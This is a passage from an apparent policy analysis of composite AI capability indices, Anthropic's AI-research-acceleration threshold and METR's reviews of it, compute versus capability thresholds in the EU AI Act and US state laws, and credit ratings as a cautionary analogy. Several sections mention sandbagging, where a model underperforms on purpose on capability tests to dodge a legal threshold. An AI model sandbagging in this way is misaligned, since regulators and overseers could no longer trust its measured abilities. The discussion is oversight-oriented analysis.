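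The record rule also makes a slowdown harder to see. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and was only 1 point above the old trend, but it didn't affect the slope because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. The rule is reasonable because labs also release models that aren't meant to be their strongest, but it makes the ratio depend on very few models.

Anthropic acknowledged that few benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the model's score. It estimates the uncertainty by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The resulting error bars are probably too narrow. For a simple average, the averages of random 80% subsets vary half as much as the averages of entirely new sets of benchmarks of the original size. If the AECI behaves similarly, the error bars should be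 about twice as wide.

### How Anthropic explained it

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It said the identifiable gains came from human research, and the people involved had confirmed that AI gave them little help. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but Anthropic withheld the details as commercially sensitive research and showed more of them only to outside reviewers.

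The company also pointed out that the slope measures past progress. Mythos Preview couldn't have helped much with its own development, so any AI help must have come from older models. For the same reason, a normal slope couldn't have shown that Mythos Preview was safe in this respect, because its effect would only appear in later models.

Staff had made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, or involved carrying out a human's plan. In a separate survey of 18 employees, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

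Such surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026), the group behind the time-horizon measure, reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR criticised the report's staff survey for its framing, small sample and broad questions.

### One jump or a faster trend?

By September, Anthropic had decided that the acceleration was over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, gave these scores:

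| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 | 156.3–165.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 157.4–167.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

All three were above the old trend by a similar margin. Anthropic took this to mean that Mythos Preview had been "a one-time event" that lifted the trend without making it steeper. But the interval for Mythos 5.1 is nearly 11 points wide, or about ten months of progress at the old pace. Five months of such uncertain scores are hardly enough to tell a steeper trend from a higher one.

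METR reached a different conclusion in November, using more data, including scores for unreleased models. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing around 15 employees and reviewing internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4.

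A mixture of the two explanations also fits the data. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. If so, Anthropic was right about the jump, but the jump doesn't account for all of the change, as METR argued.

The policy's threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, so the cause of a faster trend matters as much as its slope. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, a ratio of 1.9 becomes $1+0.8\times0.9\approx1.7$, which is below a doubling. The same calculation turns the ends of METR's interval into 1.4 and 2.4,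 so the doubling threshold lies well within the uncertainty.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), doubts that AI is the main cause. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so the company may have adopted the same technique later. METR's view is partly compatible with this, since METR thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. It is unclear why the faster pace continued through 2026, and most of the evidence that might explain it is secret.

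This uncertainty makes a threshold of exactly two awkward. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic considered it plausible in the private version that the true figure was above two. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and no measurement available to Anthropic can distinguish that from 2.

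METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. Four days after METR published its review, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threat model didn't apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to that decision and wrote that such assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes". That is harsh, but Anthropic has relied most on its own staff's qualitative judgement when deciding whether models could replace researchers. The AECI has prompted explanations so far, but it hasn't led to any decisions.

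### An outside method on inside data

Outsiders can check the method because Epoch AI's code is public. But Anthropic chooses the internal benchmarks, the breakpoints and the explanation, and the result depends on all three. Its developers may also work to improve scores on those benchmarks, and the scores could then rise faster than the models' ability.

It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would prefer, because fast progress attracts customers and investors, but crossing the threshold would invite demands for stricter safeguards. The company did publish a ratio as high as 4.3, which it could have avoided by showing only the earliest breakpoint. Its choice of benchmarks and breakpoints would be less open to suspicion if it committed to them before testing a model, as CAISI did with its list of benchmarks.

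The public index provides some independent confirmation. nostalgebraist points out that the bend in Anthropic's trend is visible in the ordinary ECI, without internal benchmarks or unreleased models. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic's choice of tests created the acceleration, but it doesn't help identify the cause.

METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on hidden evidence. Readers therefore have a second opinion from people who saw the data, but they can't check it. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

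Anthropic can add scores for models that outsiders can't test. These scores matter because a model could speed up research inside a company long before its release, or without ever being released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers unreleased models, including two, Model 1 and Model 2, that the company has no plans to release and that a public index therefore won't include.

The delay can be considerable even for models that are released. METR (2026) dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before the release. On METR's graph, AECI scores had recently been rising by about 29 points a year, or almost 4 points in 47 days. An outside index that includes models only after release misses that period, when a feedback loop would begin.

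But the unreleased models don't seem to have been far ahead in every case. dprkay notes that two models on the graph, Model 2 and an early version of Mythos 5.2, differed from public models with the same dates by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. If developers regularly reported such scores to a regulator in confidence, the regulator could see whether the gap was growing without having to publish them.

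### Does a high score mean a dangerous model?

Across many generations of models, a general score will correlate with almost any test of dangerous ability, just as most benchmarks correlate with each other. Comparisons between models of similar strength are more informative for a decision about a new model.

Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 look nearly interchangeable on the AECI, where Mythos 5.1 scored only 1.3 points higher, far less than the margin of error. But Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the cybersecurity tests Anthropic reported, including tests of building working attacks. Its gains in biology were modest. It did slightly worse on CoBench, an internal test of finding the causes of real engineering problems, though Anthropic thinks that result may be an artefact.

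The jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was similarly uneven. These are results from the system card, as shares of the maximum score:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 79% | 81% | 2 points |
| Long virology task 2 | 91% | 94% | 3 points |
| Virology questions with images | 48.3% | 57.4% | 9.1 points |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 67% | 83% | 16 points |

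Scores on the long virology tasks had little room to rise, which explains some of the difference. CyberGym also doesn't show the whole change in hacking ability. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably in a later test. This is a large change in one dangerous skill, but it doesn't show that the model could attack ordinary users, because almost all of its successes used the same two flaws and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Epoch AI also found a major advance in building attacks when it combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in a separate index.

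Developers can also try to limit a model's hacking ability without limiting its general ability. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. The model still became the best open-weight model on the Intelligence Index, so a general score alone would have overstated its ability to hack.

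But the filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had scored 33%. Much of hacking is probably ordinary programming and problem-solving, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Attackers may also be able to retrain an open-weight model on some of the missing material.

A general score also does not measure safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same underlying ability, but Fable blocks many requests for help with hacking and biology. A regulator deciding who may use a model needs to test its safeguards directly.

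### Why safety frameworks use dedicated tests

Thresholds in safety frameworks usually describe a particular kind of harm. A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mythos 5.1 met the lower threshold. Anthropic judged that it did not meet the higher one, because experts who tested it found poor strategic judgement and few original ideas. An average over hundreds of benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal these weaknesses.

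Dedicated tests can't measure further improvement once a model solves every task in every attempt, as Mythos Preview did on the 35 Cybench hacking challenges Anthropic used. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure too. A composite index is easier to extend with harder tests, so it is useful for noticing a sudden improvement even when it can't identify the danger.

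The frameworks of Anthropic's two largest rivals also define thresholds for faster AI research, but their 2025 versions don't use a composite index to measure the speed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, defines its highest level partly as completing a generation of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, has a level for models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, so it would have had a suitable method available.

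Neither company sets its thresholds by a model's rank among competitors, though OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. To use that clause, OpenAI would have to know what the rival model can do in a specific dangerous field and how well that model's safeguards work. OpenAI could learn little about either from a general ranking.

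## The EU AI Act and US state laws: compute thresholds or capability scores

Anthropic's framework governs one company's models, whereas a law must first specify which models and developers it covers. The main laws on frontier AI, including the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do this mostly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Model test | Developer test | Enforceable | Maximum penalty |
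|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | None | Since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

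The European Commission can now demand documents, get access to models and order developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird notes that California's law took effect first, and New York then rewrote its own law to match.

New York's original version also covered distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. California's law doesn't mention distillation explicitly. New York adopted California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so the distillation clause seems to have been dropped.

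The March 2026 amendment also added the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The test spares small companies paperwork but doesn't measure how capable their models are, so a startup with the world's best model and $400 million in revenue would avoid the extra duties in both New York and California.

### The EU Act already mentions benchmarks

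The EU Act leaves more room for capability tests. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission designates it after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

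The 10^25 figure in the first route is a presumption, slightly weaker than an automatic trigger. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will exceed it. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows the developer to argue at the same time that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

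The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as frontier models improve, but the 10^25 compute threshold does not. Recital 111 therefore describes compute as an "initial threshold" to adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. The Commission can make both changes, and amend the Annex XIII criteria, through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. It could therefore add a capability index to EU law without a new statute. EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 and names no benchmark or index.

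### Why compute says less than it used to

When the EU drafted its law, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, used 90 to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy staff argue that the link between compute and ability has weakened since then. Training in step-by-step reasoning is one cause. OpenAI probably made o1 by training GPT-4o to reason, using less than 10% more compute, and letting it reason for longer before each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a science exam, o1 scored 77%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

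Distillation is a bigger problem for a legal threshold, because rules typically count the compute that trained the student model and ignore the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. Tools such as web search can also make a model more capable without further training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that compute measures neither capability nor risk.

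DeepSeek-V3 shows how far off the threshold can be. DeepSeek said the model uses 37 billion parameters for each piece of text and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per piece:

$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx3.3\times10^{24}$$

V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold, yet in early 2025 it outscored GPT-4o on a composite of four benchmarks that outside experts built for the Commission. The problem also grows with time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, which is Ho and colleagues' very uncertain central estimate, then an ability that needed 10^25 operations in August 2024 needed only about 3 × 10^23 two years later.

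An index would have flagged V3 quickly and with little work for the EU's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### What compute still does better

The main advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training, whereas a capability score requires a model to test. A developer has to plan its computing budget before a large training run, so it can notify a regulator weeks before the run starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends a first notice three to four weeks ahead. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) explains that the EU Act can also cover models that developers keep for internal use, which a public index misses.

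Training compute is also harder to understate than a capability score. A developer can escape a capability threshold by making its model do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, but this doesn't change how much compute was used to train the model. Regulators can check the compute figure by comparing an estimate based on the chips and training time with one based on the sizes of the model and its training data, or by asking the cloud company that rented out the chips.

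These checks are far from perfect. Erben and colleagues say honest estimates of compute can differ by a factor of two, so a developer near the threshold could pick the lower one. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission can't easily demand records. Developers can also design training methods that keep the official compute count low. Still, a developer that fakes a compute figure has to falsify records that other people may hold, whereas it may be able to sandbag a capability test by having its model get a few answers wrong.

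Compute is not a good measure of ability, and its better defenders don't say it is. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call it the most suitable way to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny. In the later study, Erben, Heim and colleagues recommend aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations, the figure in the American laws. They note that 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million, and that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

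Raising the compute threshold would leave more models like DeepSeek-V3 below it. Erben and colleagues respond that the Commission can still designate such models individually. But someone has to notice them first, and a composite index could be most useful for this. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Such a model might have been trained very efficiently, its developer might have underreported its compute, or its score might be inflated. A regulator would want to know in each case, and a wrong score would lead to an investigation rather than impose a legal status.

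### A capability score designed for the Commission

The Joint Research Centre has also published a proposal for a capability threshold. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, tested 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of a mathematics test called MATH, and HumanEval (programming). They put the four sets of scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, the technique behind "Claudiness", to set the weights. With each benchmark score written as a fraction, the result was

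$$\text{score}=2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro}+3.27\,\text{GPQA}+2.30\,\text{MATH}+1.98\,\text{HumanEval}-5.25$$

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the reference model for illustration. It scored 0.99, and any model with at least that score would count as having high-impact capabilities. After adjusting for scale, each benchmark had between 23 and 26% of the total weight, so the statistics made little difference. They therefore also offer a simpler version in which the regulator sets the weights, which would be easier to explain to a court.

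When they removed one benchmark at a time, the order of only about 3 to 4% of all pairs of models reversed, and they concluded that the method was robust enough for practical use. That seems fair for a ranking, but the reliability of a threshold depends on the few models close to it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, and about three more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would have brought it level with GPT-4o. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 1.11, could have fallen below the threshold by getting about seven more of those questions wrong.

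Test failures had even larger effects. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. To save money, the proposal would exempt, without further tests, any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. R1 scored 50% in this run, so it would have been exempt, although DeepSeek had reported 84%. The table's score of 73% for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on the hardest mathematics problems is almost certainly an error, since GPT-4o scored 48%.

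Hobbhahn and colleagues call their data a mock example with "many known failures" and say a real version would have to be far more rigorous. They also recommend letting the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator gets much better performance with the same method. That would deal with both R1 and sandbagging, but the regulator would have to run the tests, which would lose much of the saving in staff time.

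They also rely on reputation to deter sandbagging, since a low score makes a model look bad to customers. This should work for a developer that advertises its benchmark results, but less well if the developer can report results at one effort setting to the regulator and advertise results at another.

### "Models scoring above 50 on the Intelligence Index"

A law that applied to "models scoring above 50 on the Intelligence Index" would have covered different models from one month to the next in 2026, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in the index.

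| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (August) | 51 (September) | Still covered, by one point |
| Kimi K3 | 57 (July) | At most 47 (September) | Covered, then exempt |
| Best open-weight model in October | About 55 (version 4.3) | 46 (version 5) | Covered, then exempt |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None | 50 (version 5) | Depends on the decimals |

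Kimi K3 was as capable in September as in July, and people who had downloaded it still had it, but its developer's duties would have ended. When version 5 came out, the law would have covered Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps Google, and apparently no one else, without any legislator having decided that it should.

If new tests lower every score by a fifth, a model needs 62.5 on the old edition to reach the legal threshold of 50 on the new one. The company would have raised the threshold by a quarter just by making its tests harder.

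The clause also leaves out the effort setting, which alone can move Claude Opus 5.5's score from one side of 50 to the other. A workable clause would have to specify the edition, the effort setting, the tester and the rounding rule.

Naming the edition of the index keeps the meaning of a score of 50 constant, but a fixed edition becomes less useful over time. As models improve, the clause would eventually cover ordinary models as well as frontier ones. Erben and colleagues make the same complaint about the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Test questions also leak into training data. And once Artificial Analysis switches to a newer edition, somebody has to pay to keep running the old one on new models.

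Setting the threshold by a reference model, as the Joint Research Centre proposes, handles rescaling better. If the law covers every model that scores at least as high as Claude Opus 5, harder tests lower the threshold along with every model's score. But new tests can still change how models rank, and the regulator has to keep the reference model available for retesting after its developer withdraws it. The regulator also has to choose a newer reference from time to time if the law is meant to track the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest reviewing the tests and the threshold every six months.

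### Letting a company update the law

The legislature could instead write "the current edition of the Intelligence Index" into the law. The law would then stay up to date without amendment, but Artificial Analysis would decide whom it covers. Similar dependence on private judgements led Congress to order credit ratings removed from federal rules after the 2008 financial crisis.

A US federal regulation can incorporate a private publication, but only the edition the government has approved, not later ones. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a telecoms charge that a private company helps to calculate, because the agency makes the final decision. A company could therefore probably supply a capability score, as long as a public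 body decides its legal consequences. For state laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the limits depend on state constitutions, which differ.

The EU has a similar principle. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice allowed public authorities to delegate clearly defined executive tasks, but not wide discretion. Calculating an average is a clearly defined task, but deciding that coding should count for 25% of capability looks much more like discretion.

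As a compromise, a public body could approve each new edition. The Commission could do so by delegated act. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act of this kind, and Artificial Analysis issued four versions of its index in September 2026 alone. Approving one edition a year seems feasible if the index maker agrees to keep that edition running.

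### The Benchmark Ceiling

An index might lose validity even after careful approval, because putting it into law changes the incentives of everyone involved. *The Benchmark Ceiling*, by Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, argues this with a simple economic model in which a benchmark score is the sum of the AI model's true quality, a systematic bias, and noise that grows as the benchmark loses validity. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, so a fixed set of questions saturates as AI improves. New questions then have to be harder, and fewer experts can write them.

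Esposito and Zhang conclude that private companies will spend too little on renewal, because most of the benefit goes to others. They also show that developers gain more from influencing a benchmark when more depends on the score. A developer can gain without changing any weights if the index maker includes tests that the developer's models happen to be good at.

The model predicts the direction of effects but not their size, so it can't show whether a given index is already too unreliable for legal use. The evidence on cost is also indirect. Among more than 1,000 professionals on the platform micro1, those doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter. This suggests that top expertise is scarce, but not that good questions cost more as AI improves. Micro1 supplies such experts, so it would benefit if governments followed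 the paper's advice to spend more on them.

The Intelligence Index partly contradicts the prediction about renewal, because Artificial Analysis, a private company, replaced most of the index's tests within a year. But the company gets most of those tests from outside suppliers, which fits the idea that one company can't recover the full cost.

For regulation, Esposito and Zhang would keep the live questions secret but publish the procedures, including who writes the questions, how the index maker checks for leaks and when it retires a test. They also want public funding and independence from the companies being tested. Secrecy is a sensible protection against gaming, but it conflicts with the EU Act. A developer has to tell the Commission within two weeks that its model meets the condition, and it can't do this without being able to run the test. For this reason, Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer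 public benchmarks, with hidden questions as an option for catching developers that have trained on the test or underperformed on purpose.

A compute threshold avoids the conflict because a developer can calculate its own compute. With a capability threshold, the regulator could let developers use a public test to decide whether to notify it, and use a private test to check them. It would have to decide in advance which result counts if the two differ.

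## Credit ratings in financial regulation

In 1931, US bank regulators first attached legal consequences to bond ratings issued by private companies. In 2010, after inflated ratings had helped cause a financial crisis, Congress ordered federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. AI indices have no such history, so credit ratings are some of the best evidence of what could happen if a law relied on an AI index.

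A credit rating is an opinion, given as a grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay. S&P's grades run from AAA down to D, which means the borrower is in default. Investors call bonds "investment grade" if they are rated in the BBB range or higher, and "speculative" or "junk" if they are rated lower.

### From investors' manuals to bank rules

John Moody published the first ratings, of railroad bonds, for investors in 1909. In 1930, Gustav Osterhus of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used ratings to express the safety of a bank's whole bond portfolio in one number, as Partnoy (1999) recounts in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* In 1931, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let them value bonds rated BBB or higher at their purchase price but required them to write down lower-rated bonds.

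In February 1936, the Comptroller banned national banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to "recognized rating manuals" for the definition. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues counted as speculative. Bankers protested that ratings reflected only past performance and would give banks a false sense of security. The Comptroller replied that bank directors were still responsible for their banks' investments and that he had not meant to delegate the decision. In practice, dealers could rarely sell banks bonds rated below BBB. Agencies had previously rated bonds only after they were sold, but issuers now had a new reason to get a rating before the sale.

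The 1936 rule didn't specify whose manuals counted. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set capital rules for securities brokers in 1975, it created a category of "nationally recognized" rating agencies and immediately admitted Moody's, S&P and Fitch, according to Competition Policy International, an antitrust publisher. When calculating its capital, a broker had to deduct part of each security's market value, and the size of the deduction depended on these agencies' ratings. Hundreds of later rules and official documents also used ratings. Money market funds, for instance, could buy only highly rated bonds.

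The Basel II agreement of 2004 took the idea into international bank rules. Under its standard method, a bank's minimum capital for a corporate bond was 8% of the amount it held, multiplied by a risk weight that depended on the rating:

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital for $100 million of bonds |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A+ to A− | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB+ to BB− | 100% | $8 million |
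| Below BB− | 150% | $12 million |
| Unrated | 100% | $8 million |

A very weak company was therefore better off without a rating. US regulators had adopted similar weights for mortgage securities in 2001. A bank needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million for the same amount of AAA securities made from such loans.

### Payment by issuers and the "regulatory licence"

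Rating agencies originally earned their money by selling subscriptions to investors. By 2005, about 90% of their revenue came from the issuers of the bonds they rated, according to a passage by Partnoy quoted in Varma's *Partnoy on Rating Agencies*. Charging investors is difficult because anyone can use a rating for free once it is public. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends payment by issuers because it gives the whole market ratings on a common scale. But issuers want high ratings, which lower their borrowing costs, and can take their business to another agency.

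The usual answer to this worry is that an agency known for inaccurate ratings would soon lose its customers. Partnoy argues that regulation weakens this constraint, using the example of an imaginary company that grades meat. While buyers are free to ignore its grades, the company has to be accurate. If the government then allows people to buy only meat that an approved company has graded A, sellers need the grade whether or not anyone believes it. The company can give an A to meat full of fat and filler as long as it keeps its approval, and it can charge more because few competitors are approved. It is then selling what Partnoy calls a regulatory licence.

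The Basel weights show how much such a licence could be worth. Raising a bond's rating from BBB to AA− reduced the capital a bank had to hold against $100 million of it by $6.4 million. If capital costs the bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowing, the higher rating saves the bank $640,000 a year, even if the bank knows the rating is wrong.

Partnoy's historical evidence is that ratings became more important in the 1930s and after 1973, when regulators were writing them into rules, but not between 1940 and 1973, when regulators added little. This evidence is limited because it rests on two periods, and bond markets also changed in other ways. Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, told the SEC in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was a "chronic sickness" in the business, even though Moody's was one of the companies thought to profit from it.

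### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Banks made mortgage securities by pooling loans and dividing the pool into layers, called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top one could be much safer than the loans. How much safer depends on whether the loans tend to default together. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 20 default. The chance of a loss is less than one in a thousand if the defaults are independent, but one in ten if the loans either all default or all survive.

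The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, used Moody's as its case study. *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides* (Angelides, 2010) reports that Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day. Only four American companies had that rating in 2010. The mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006 were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83% of them. House prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak when the mass downgrades began in July 2007.

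From 1998 to 2007, Moody's revenue from rating complex products grew by 523%. A former manager, Eric Kolchinsky, testified that Moody's "could not turn a deal down". ThinkAdvisor's *Financial Crisis Committee Grills Moody's on Ratings Failures* (2010) reports that managing directors' performance reviews depended on the market share of the deals they rated.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, looked for inflated ratings in one big agency's data on 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of bonds, loans or other securities that banks divided into tranches. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that its own model would have rated AAA. On average, the agency's AAA share was 12.1 percentage points higher than the model's, and 84% of the agency's adjustments were upward.

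| CDOs, grouped by the model's result | AAA share under the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | 85.3% | About zero | 85.3% |

The adjustments hid most of the difference between these two groups. Griffin and Tang could not explain them by the managers' experience, insurance or other protections for investors, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. This suggests that the adjustments did not reflect useful information that the model lacked. In the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012) conclude that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. The study covers one agency and measures downgrades rather than losses. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Ichimura, 2009) reports write-downs on CDOs of this kind of $34.1 billion at Citigroup, $33.2 billion at AIG and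 $26.1 billion at Merrill Lynch.

The economists Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs of ratings shopping, in which an issuer approaches several agencies and uses the most favourable rating. They found that tranches rated by only one agency, especially S&P, were more likely to be downgraded, and their downgrades were larger. These tranches may, however, have been worse for reasons unrelated to shopping. Ratings shopping has the same selection effect as Arena, where developers could publish the best of several private results. If three agencies are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the highest of their ratings will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

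Ratings were only one cause of the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also blamed regulators, excessive borrowing and bad management. It said major firms "blindly relied on credit rating agencies as their arbiters of risk". Citigroup's chief executive testified that even a multibillion-dollar holding of mortgage securities would not have drawn his attention if the ratings were high.

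### Corporate ratings held up better

Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds were much more informative. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency, to study how competition affected these ratings. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they checked whether ratings from Moody's and S&P changed more where Fitch's share grew more.

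As Fitch's market share grew, ratings rose, were less closely related to bond yields and predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. This is probably because the older agencies had less future profit to protect and so less reason to guard their reputations.

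Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the weaker ratings. But company accounts predicted default at least as well in industries where Fitch was strong, so Fitch probably hadn't just expanded into industries where defaults were hard to foresee. Ratings shopping is also an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did.

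Even the weaker ratings separated safer companies from riskier ones, as did older ratings. Between 1900 and 1943, Moody's top-rated bonds had a default rate of 10%, compared with over 40% for bonds rated just below investment grade. Griffin and Tang also cite a study by Cheng and Neamtiu that found bond ratings became more accurate and timely after 2002, in the years before mortgage ratings failed.

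A bank can redesign a CDO to get a better rating more easily than a company can redesign itself. Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they could often predict the rating and change the size of the tranches before requesting it. AI models are more like CDOs in this respect, because a developer can run a public benchmark, see where its model falls short and train it again.

### Removing ratings from US rules

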